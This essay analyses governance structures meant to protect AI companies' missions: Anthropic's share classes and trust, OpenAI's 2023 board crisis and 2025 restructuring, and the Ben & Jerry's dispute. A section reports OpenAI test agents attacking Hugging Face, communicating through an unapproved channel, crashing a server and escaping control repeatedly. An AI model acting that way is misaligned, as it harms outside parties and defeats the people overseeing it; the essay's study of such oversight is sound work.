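Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to pay less for the stock. If any did, demand from other buyers more than offset this. The shares, offered at $83, opened at $111.50 and were trading at around $99 later that day. This weakens the argument that a company must give up an unusual structure to raise large sums. The high price would be less encouraging if investors paid it because they expect the mission never to cost them anything.

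Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed that expectation on the day of the listing. Hindustan Times quotes his promise to pace the training and deployment of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe and will stay under human control. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." This is close in substance to the commitment to pause that Anthropic had removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy nine months earlier. But the new promise is in a message from the chief executive. It does not name a capability level at which the company would have to stop, so an outsider would find it hard to show that Anthropic had broken it.

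Amodei had been less categorical in an interview that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in February in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. He acknowledged the struggle to balance safety with commercial pressure. Anthropic's record supports both statements. In a public exchange with the critic Nathan Calvin, Amodei listed safety choices that had cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological questions aggressively, clashing with the Department of War and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these were expensive but notes that other considerations forced several of them. Calvin's own list included the abandoned commitment to pause and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research.

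Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares Anthropic's valuation when it made its commitment to pause, around $4 billion, with its valuation in the month it dropped that commitment, $380 billion. The writer does not claim that one caused the other, and the dates alone cannot show whether it did. Anthropic's models and its rivals' models improved enormously over the same period, so a company with no investors might also have decided that pausing alone was pointless, though it would have lost much less money by pausing anyway.

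### The five days when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman

A mission guardian is a person or body appointed to protect a company's mission, with power over the company but no financial stake in it. OpenAI's independent directors had this role in 2023. They answered to no investor, and Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors' only obligation appears to have been to carry out the nonprofit's mission.

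On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the chairman, resigned in protest. Microsoft, which owned nearly half of the for-profit subsidiary, learned of Altman's dismissal just minutes beforehand.

Microsoft and another investor, Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. This was a defensible reading of the board's duty, even if it sounds reckless. A nonprofit that exists to make AGI benefit humanity has no obligation to keep an AI company alive if it believes the company has become a danger.

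The directors had the legal power to act on that view, but they could not make employees stay. On November 19 they appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and Microsoft responded by offering Altman, Brockman and their colleagues jobs on a new research team. The next day, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. They included Mira Murati, whom the board had initially chosen to replace Altman, and Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped dismiss him.

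On November 22 the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Every director except Adam D'Angelo agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

Money was one reason for the staff's revolt. A chapter on OpenAI and Anthropic in the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* calls employees with large stakes in future profits "superstakeholders". It argues that the two companies took influence away from shareholders but left their missions exposed to staff who also gain from profit. The numbers at OpenAI fit this account, but the letter doesn't establish why each person signed. Some may have trusted Altman more than the board, or signed because their colleagues had. Their threat to leave would have been much weaker without the offer from Microsoft, which had the money and computing power to take in almost the entire company.

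Accounts also differ on why the board dismissed Altman. Fried and Reiter write that safety concerns apparently played at least some part, citing reports that Altman had clashed with a director, Helen Toner, over a research paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. But *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an outside review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety.

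These explanations overlap more than they seem to. The board learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened, according to press reports that Fried and Reiter cite. Directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them cannot oversee safety, even if no particular product alarms them. Still, the review's finding makes it hard to treat the episode as simply an attempt to stop dangerous AI.

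### How Ben & Jerry's directors took on Unilever

The other well-known case is Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to give an independent board primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Nine of the board's eleven directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not dismiss them. Unilever ran the finances and operations and appointed the chief executive.

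For two decades the two sides kept their conflicts private. By their own account, the directors had some success. In 2008 the chief executive wanted to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that closing it would devastate the local economy and go against the mission, and Unilever kept the factory open.

In July 2021 the directors of Ben & Jerry's decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. The company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added to the announcement that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. Israeli law forbids companies from refusing sales based on location, so the brand could not easily leave the territories and stay in Israel.

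Unilever suffered for a decision it had opposed. At least half a dozen US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee, Avi Zinger, sued. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of its market value very quickly, though it also published disappointing results around then. Gioino gives a larger figure of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. The ice cream dispute cannot account for all of that fall, because Unilever's failed attempt to buy the drug company GSK's consumer-health business also unsettled investors in January 2022. The states' sales are easier to attribute to the dispute, and New York's fund alone held $111 million in Unilever securities.

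Unilever undid the decision in June 2022, shortly before Zinger's licence was due to end. It settled Zinger's lawsuit by transferring everything needed to run the business in Israel and the territories, including rights to the brand name in Hebrew and Arabic. The transfer made Zinger, until then a licensee, an owner who could sell the ice cream indefinitely. The directors sued, and Unilever settled that December on terms that included paying $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups and buying almonds from Palestinian farmers.

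Unilever later moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. As the separation took effect in late 2025, Magnum imposed a nine-year limit on the independent directors' terms, which forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging these changes in court.

### Whether guardians can be worse than useless

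Legal scholars usually worry that mission guardians will do too little to protect the mission, because the company always needs money and nobody rewards a guardian for turning it down. Fried and Reiter accept this and add that guardians may also do too much. A director of a normal company can lose the job if investors are unhappy, but guardians who appoint their own successors answer to nobody, and a mission such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for anyone to measure how well they serve it. They can therefore take large risks with other people's money to pursue their own interpretation of the mission.

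Fried and Reiter define "Ben & Jerry's risk" as the danger that guardians will harm investors and defeat their own mission at the same time. They argue that this has happened twice. The Ben & Jerry's directors cost Unilever a great deal, and the sales they opposed became permanent as a result. OpenAI's directors nearly destroyed the company, and most of them then left while Altman stayed. Sutskever and Murati, whom the paper counts among the more safety-minded researchers, later left to found competing companies. Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement, in which a large enough majority of shareholders can end the trust's power, and they predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove.

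The paper discloses that Fried was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes. Its account of the events is still detailed and well documented, but it is harder to judge how much can be inferred from them.

Only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic meet the paper's definition, and only the first two had guardians whom investors could not legally remove. Even if just one in three such arrangements failed, two chosen at random would both fail one time in nine. Fried and Reiter have good reasons for leaving out other companies with unusual owners. Patagonia and Bosch have no outside investors, and the foundation that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk needs the company's profits to fund its own work. But these exclusions leave very little evidence, and Fried and Reiter say that guardians might work well elsewhere, even indefinitely.

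The OpenAI case also fits the theory less well than the Ben & Jerry's case. The directors put investors' money at risk, but the investors did not lose it. By spring 2026 OpenAI was worth around $852 billion, so anyone who had kept a stake since 2023 had done extremely well. Fried and Reiter argue that the damage was the same whatever the directors' motive. That is true of the danger to investors, but whether the directors achieved the opposite of their aim depends partly on what the aim was. If the outside review is right that they acted because they no longer trusted Altman, they failed to remove him, which is a more ordinary kind of failure.

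More importantly, both boards lost because companies with money or jobs to offer had more power than they did. Unilever controlled Ben & Jerry's business and could hand part of it to Zinger, and Microsoft could hire OpenAI's staff. Although nobody could legally remove the board members, most were gone within five days at OpenAI and within five years at Ben & Jerry's. *Social Mission Impossible*, a 2024 law review article on Ben & Jerry's, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Fried and Reiter. It argues that the structure left the mission exposed to an unchecked parent company, and that the law should require such parents to protect the mission.

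Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI within weeks of Altman's return. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) summarises his argument that a company serious about its social purpose has to constrain both investors and executives. OpenAI's structure denied investors control of the board but did much less to constrain a chief executive whom nearly all the staff would follow. Tallarita expects even creative structures to struggle against "amoral drift", the tendency of a company with social aims to slide towards profit, and wrote that nobody had yet designed a watertight one.

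OpenAI abandoned its profit cap and Anthropic abandoned its commitment to pause, and both decisions fit that prediction. Even Fried and Reiter expect the same in the near term. They doubt that OpenAI's present directors will provoke another crisis, because the directors know that engineers can take a cancelled project to a rival, and may well be tempted to put profit or growth ahead of the mission. Their warning about guardians who do too much is mainly about unforeseeable successors decades from now. It deserves some weight, since nobody in 2000 expected an ice cream company's board to end up in a legal battle over Israel, and OpenAI's mission is even more open to interpretation. But while AI companies need this much capital, the more pressing danger is that guardians will do too little.

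More legal power would not have been enough for OpenAI's directors to win in 2023. They could already fire Altman and keep their seats, but if they had held out, most of the staff might have carried on the same work at Microsoft, which had no mission guardians. To win, the directors would have needed the staff's support or some assurance that work they stopped at OpenAI would not resume elsewhere. A board can earn its staff's support by explaining its reasons, which OpenAI's board largely failed to do, but it cannot by itself keep other companies from resuming the work. Fried and Reiter concede that guardians at one or two companies will do society little good if rivals without guardians rush to take up whatever they abandon.

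## Control by a nonprofit: OpenAI since 2025

OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control of the company in 2023 and still lost its fight with Sam Altman within five days. Since the restructuring of October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled less. The powers it kept are formally better protected, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 written concessions from the company and can go to court if OpenAI ignores them.

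### Votes and shares

The Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors because it holds special stock called Class N. Separately, it held a 26% stake at closing in ordinary stock, which OpenAI says is the same type every other owner holds.

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of about $852 billion, its largest round so far according to Daiwa Institute of Research (2026). Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3% if all of that money bought new shares. The round did not change the Foundation's right to appoint directors.

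Owners of ordinary stock can help to remove directors, though. When the restructuring closed, Not For Private Gain pointed out that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can dismiss a director of OpenAI Group, up to one-third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's 26% stake was too small to block such a vote alone, but if it voted against removal, the other shareholders would have needed about 90% of their own votes and could not have succeeded without Microsoft's 27% stake. With the Foundation at 22.3%, they would need about 86%. The Foundation would choose the replacement, so shareholders could not install a director of their own, but they could make it risky for sitting directors to be cautious.

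### The committee that can stop a release

On most questions, OpenAI Group's directors balance the mission against shareholders' returns, as the directors of any public benefit corporation do. On "safety and security issues", they may consider only the mission. If delaying a new model by three months would cost shareholders a billion dollars, the directors must ignore that loss when deciding whether the model is safe enough to release, but they may consider shareholders' returns when setting its price. Not For Private Gain criticized the stricter rule for not explicitly covering other decisions in which money and mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

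Even on safety, the rule leaves directors some room to consider money. A director may sincerely believe that AGI will benefit humanity only if OpenAI stays ahead of its rivals, and that staying ahead requires revenue. That director could count the lost billion as damage to the mission. A regulator would struggle to tell this reasoning from ordinary commercial reasoning, since both lead to the same vote.

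The main safeguard is the Safety and Security Committee. It is a committee of the Foundation's board, so its members must act for the mission when they serve on it. The committee oversees how the company handles safety when it develops and releases models. It can require protective measures and even halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. Under the California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI, the committee's chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but may attend all of the Group's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. The other committee members may sit on both boards.

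Accounts differ on who decides whether to release a model. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reports that the committee has final authority. Stokel-Walker writes that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or a delegate decides whether it is safe enough to release. Both accounts can be right if the committee can overrule Altman.

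It is less clear whether a release can go ahead if the committee does nothing. The California agreement gives the committee an "effective approval right", which suggests that a model cannot be released without its consent. If the committee could only halt releases, each one would go ahead unless it objected in time. An approval right would give a group of part-time directors much more power, because the company would have to bring them the evidence. The details are in a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group and in a board resolution from September 2024. OpenAI has published neither, although it agreed to give the contract to California's attorney general.

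### Better than the first plan, weaker than the old structure

Under OpenAI's first proposal, in December 2024, the nonprofit would have run charitable programmes and had only a minority shareholder's say over the business. The table summarises a comparison that the group Not For Private Gain made between this plan, the structure OpenAI had used since 2019, and the final outcome.

| Feature | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
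| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | None | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Yes, through the nonprofit's control of the business | None over the business | Covers the nonprofit's remaining powers and the concessions |
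| Majority of independent directors | Yes | No requirement | Yes |
| Nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No |
| Stop-and-assist clause | Yes | No by default | Yes, with the rest of the Charter |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | About 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a warrant for more shares |

The attorneys general improved greatly on the first plan, but compared with the old structure, the public lost a nonprofit that could have set prices, chosen partners and decided what to do with AGI on the basis of the mission alone. Not For Private Gain called the result both a substantial improvement and a significant downgrade, depending on the comparison. Transformer described it as largely consistent with the status quo, since the nonprofit still technically controlled the business, but cautioned that the two boards were virtually identical and that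 the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. Transformer's account fairly describes the practice in 2025, but a future board that wanted to put the mission first in every decision would have less legal power to do so than under the old structure.

OpenAI's account is more favourable. Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote that the company has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry", that its mission and commercial success now advance together, and that the talks with the attorneys general had improved the outcome. When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, it said the profit cap had made sense when one AGI developer seemed likely to dominate, but not now that there were many. Mission and commercial success often do advance together, but the rule about safety decisions is meant for cases in which they don't.

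The warrant in the last row of the table may also affect how the Foundation weighs speed against caution. It gives the Foundation more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold. Not For Private Gain interprets this as a rise within 15 years and raises the concern that the Foundation, including its safety committee, therefore has a reason to favour fast growth. OpenAI describes a tenfold rise "after 15 years". If only the price at the end of that period counts, the Foundation has less reason to hurry and more reason to avoid a disaster that would destroy the company's value. OpenAI has not published the full terms.

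The attorneys general now oversee a smaller part of OpenAI, but they have regular opportunities to do so. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet with the office twice a year, and senior managers of OpenAI Group every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice of a change of control, a cut in the rights of its Class N stock, a move of either headquarters out of California, or a change in the Group's mission. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review such a transaction.

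Both offices also keep their ordinary power over charities. According to Not For Private Gain, they could intervene if the Foundation failed to remove directors who were undermining the mission, or if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The Delaware and California Departments of Justice presented the outcome as a success for safety. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized".

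### Nine people on two boards

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and advised the federal government, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he also joined the board of OpenAI's for-profit company, but according to the Foundation's announcement he is only a non-voting observer there. The difference matters because OpenAI had promised that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director, in addition to the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, would serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment fulfilled this promise seven weeks before the deadline.

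The other nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. The Foundation's main power is to dismiss Group directors who neglect the mission, but these nine would be judging a board they belong to. If the Foundation needs six votes to act, Kolter and Christiano would have to persuade four of them.

The two jobs also come with different duties. On the Group's board, a director may weigh profits when voting on, say, a partnership, but on the Foundation's board the same director owes loyalty to the mission alone when deciding whether the Group is being run properly. The agreements require annual training to help directors keep these roles apart. OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer provides it with outside lawyers.

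The nonprofit's directors learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Some overlap is useful because it should be harder to withhold information from directors who attend the Group's meetings. But the committee's chair already attends as an observer, without a second set of duties, and OpenAI could let more of the Foundation's directors do the same.

Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law interviewed by Stokel-Walker, considers the settlement stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals but doubts that directors of both the Foundation and the Group can easily resist the attraction of profit. In September, Not For Private Gain reported that six of the Foundation's then ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer. OpenAI promised that a majority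 of the Group's directors would be independent, but the agreement lets the Group's board decide who qualifies.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. One of its examples is a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the restructuring, while Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held Cerebras shares. The assessment treats this as self-dealing. The shareholdings are a clear conflict of interest, but they do not show that OpenAI paid too much or bought the wrong chips. To judge that, an outsider would need to know who approved the contract and whether the three took part in the decision.

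The report card appears to come from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations. In May 2026 the coalition asked Bonta to revisit the deal because of evidence from the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

### Two requests for delay

The same trial produced the best public evidence that the Foundation uses its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for information or more data before its final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He added that the company had not pushed back, according to the transcript cited by Not For Private Gain.

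This sworn testimony comes from the person best placed to know, and the mention of a final review suggests that the committee looks at models routinely, not only in emergencies. The testimony does not cover which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what changed as a result. The dates are not public either, so one or both requests may predate the restructuring. The lack of pushback might mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for a delay that would seriously hurt the company.

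Even so, the testimony counters the most sweeping criticisms. When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The dismissal of Altman in 2023 was an obvious attempt to do so, though it failed. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ultimately put money ahead of mission whenever the two are in tension. That describes well how OpenAI's structure has changed over the years, but a company that accepts delays from a safety committee does not always put money first.

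The committee's lack of staff is a more serious concern. Its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to supervising OpenAI Group, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. It still had no chief executive. The Foundation might have oversight staff it has not announced, but Taylor's testimony at the trial suggests otherwise. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor replied that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so Taylor was not denying that the Foundation has an oversight role, but this is a strange division of work for the chair of both boards to describe.

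The Foundation could provide the committee with analysts. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee had no analysts, it would be because the Foundation's directors chose not to provide them. Nine of those directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, which the Foundation oversees.

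Not For Private Gain also checked OpenAI's record on all 20 concessions. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliant on eight, where little public evidence confirmed compliance but none contradicted it. It found potential noncompliance on three: considering only the mission in safety decisions, resourcing the nonprofit, and having a majority of independent directors. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The attorneys general can get some of the information unavailable to the public at their private meetings.

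*OpenAI Report Card* is harsher on safety and less careful. It criticizes OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams since the restructuring, but the closures it describes took place over about two years. The restructuring agreement was one year old, so at least one team must have been dissolved before it.

### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the attack as the most severe activity of its kind by the company's models and attributes it mainly to a research model used only inside the company.

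The committee oversees model development and can require protective measures, so it could have demanded better isolation and monitoring, or a stop to the tests until OpenAI provided them. Its power to halt a release would not have helped, since OpenAI was not releasing this model.

Not For Private Gain describes several warnings that OpenAI had. In May an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating with each other through an unapproved channel. On June 27 staff connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. According to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

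Continuing the tests in June and resuming them in July were both safety decisions, so under the restructuring agreements commercial pressure should not have influenced them. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it did. The company has not disclosed whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings, took part in either decision or asked for any safeguards before the attack.

The committee may not have known about the warnings. Under the published terms, its chair receives the information that goes to OpenAI Group's board. If managers treated the warnings as a technical problem and did not tell that board, the chair had no clear right to hear about them. The unpublished contract may entitle the chair to more information. If it does not, requiring the company to report every serious escape or loss of control directly to the committee would be an obvious improvement and would burden the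 company very little.

After the attack, OpenAI announced a review by the company and external advisers, with "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). The committee should supervise such a review, but it is badly placed to judge its own part in the events. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) paired the company's technical report with an outside investigation by METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, another safety group. The two groups investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Not For Private Gain was still asking about the committee's role a few weeks later.

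In response, OpenAI promised tighter controls on agents, more isolated test environments and much more spending on the ability to intervene quickly (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models so that it could do safety and security work, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage (summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*). If the committee required that pause, it would be the best example so far of the nonprofit slowing the business down, but OpenAI presents it as the company's own decision.

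On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that the company has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had published detailed reports and engaged constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

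Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to businesses generally, and not for breach of the restructuring agreement. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct, and the court has not yet ruled. But if the accusation is true, the regular meetings did not give Bonta's office what it needed. The agreement promises "timely information" at those meetings but does not specify which records OpenAI must hand over or how soon it must report an incident.

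### The first annual report and a share listing

OpenAI Group also agreed to publish a report at least once a year demonstrating its progress toward the mission. It had not done so by early September 2026, and no report seems to have appeared by early December, more than thirteen months after the restructuring. The agreement gives no exact date, so OpenAI could argue that a later report would still cover the first year, though that is a generous reading of "at least annually".

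Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to define "safety and security", describe the committee's resources and interventions, and explain what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack. It also wanted OpenAI to state clearly whether the Foundation would keep its powers if OpenAI sold shares to the public. According to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026. Its finance chief has told employees to expect the offering in 2027 or sooner.

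By default, the Foundation's powers would survive a listing. Selling ordinary shares does not affect the Class N stock, and OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to let other shareholders elect directors or to reduce the Foundation's special rights. The agreement with California would also remain in force, since neither side can end it alone. But a listing could make it easier for the other shareholders to remove directors. If new shares cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, they would need about 78% of their own votes to do so, down from 90% at closing.

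The larger weakness is that the Foundation controls the company only while it holds the Class N stock, and the California Attorney General's agreement lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give that stock up. Investors might pay more for shares in a company that no nonprofit controls, and nine of the board's eleven members would also be directors of the company selling the shares. Giving up control would probably trigger the 21 days' notice, and an attorney general could sue to stop it as a breach of the directors' duty to the mission.

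The committee is more exposed to gradual change. The agreement states that the committee "will continue to have" the authority to halt releases, so abolishing that authority would be a breach. But the Foundation and OpenAI Group could try to amend their unpublished contract so that fewer decisions need the committee's approval. They would have to inform the attorney general, but not the public or the people buying the shares, unless securities law required it.

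## Control by an independent trust: Anthropic

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, and none of them sits on its board. Anthropic's founders thus avoided two conflicts of interest that the OpenAI Foundation has. The Foundation owns a large stake in the company it controls and shares nine directors with it. But Anthropic's trustees have less power than the Foundation. They cannot halt the release of a model, and they can be sure of choosing only three of Anthropic's seven directors, although news reports usually say they choose four.

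### A trust with a purpose instead of beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's lawyers used a purpose trust, a less common form that Delaware allows. Its trustees serve a purpose that Morley and colleagues describe as mirroring the company's own. They must make sure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, the trust agreement gives the right to enforce it to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

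The trust holds a special class of Anthropic stock, Class T, which lets the trustees elect and remove directors. At first they could elect one of the five directors. The number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, and in 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. Anthropic started with one director because it wanted to be able to correct an experimental design, and because it thought a young company often works best with few people to consult.

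Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors for one-year terms after consulting the company. The trustees own no shares, get none of the profits and are paid only for their time, according to Anthropic. They can ask for any information that reasonably serves the trust's purpose, but the company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information.

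Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, is the only one of the first five trustees who remains. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Paul Christiano, another of the five, now serves on the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists Shah's colleagues as of October 2026: Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. One seat was vacant. None of these trustees has made a career in AI safety research, the field Anthropic names first when it describes the expertise trustees should have.

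Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust. Cuéllar created the vacancy in August by leaving to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee, but trustees who might later work for the company may be less independent, even if they own no shares, because they have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Any waiting period that the trust agreement may require was short enough to allow Cuéllar's move.

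### Five classes of shares

Anthropic divided its stock into five classes for its November 2026 listing and told investors that the structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes who holds each class and what it does.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
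| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, and generally has no other vote | No |

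The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of directors outside Class T. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that selling more Class A shares does not reduce the founders' 50.1%. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority of them directs the whole 50.1%. Four founders who agree can therefore win a general vote even if the other three and every public shareholder oppose them. If the founders cannot reach a majority, their 50.1% generally follows the Class A shareholders' vote.

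A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. But a founder who keeps only 2% of the Class A shares held at the listing keeps an equal vote, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. The founders can therefore give away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do, without giving up any control.

The founders' special share starts to lapse once two or fewer founders or their successors remain, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. After a transition period, ordinary shareholders would decide the elections that the founders decide now. The board would then split into three groups, with one group up for election each year.

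While the trust exists, those staggered elections add little protection against a hostile buyer. If the board still had seven seats, a buyer who won every ordinary election would get only three of them. The staggering would matter more if the trust no longer existed, because no more than three seats would be up for election each year and a buyer would need to win two annual elections to reach four.

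### The seventh director

*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz, reports that the trust chooses four of the seven directors. The Straits Times gives the same number. In its prospectus, Anthropic writes more cautiously that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board.

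The word "generally" covers an important exception, which Boston 25 News explains in its account of the filing. The trust elects three directors. The other shareholders elect three more, and the founders decide those elections with their 50.1%. The trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The trust can therefore fill only three of the four Class T seats alone.

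If the trustees and the founders disagreed over whether to delay a powerful model, and every director sided with whoever elected them, the outcome would depend on the seventh seat.

| The seventh seat | Directors on the trust's side | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The committee has accepted a nominee who agrees with the trust | 4 of 7 | The trust's side wins |
| The committee has refused the trust's nominees, and the seat is empty | 3 of 6 | A tie |
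| A director who agrees with the founders holds the seat, and the committee refuses to remove that person | 3 of 7 | The founders' side wins |

When the committee refuses consent, the trust alone can still replace its own three directors. Those three can deny the founders' side a majority if the seventh seat is empty, but they cannot pass anything themselves, including a decision to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. A tied vote normally defeats a proposal. A tie would therefore block the model's release if managers need the board's approval, but if they don't, it would defeat any motion by the trust's directors to stop the release.

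Amodei may also be able to break tied votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the certificate of incorporation in force shortly before the listing gave the chief executive this power, as long as the chief executive was a director and had no conflict of interest. If Anthropic kept the rule, the founders' side would win a tied vote on the model, but Amodei could not use it to settle a vote on his own dismissal.

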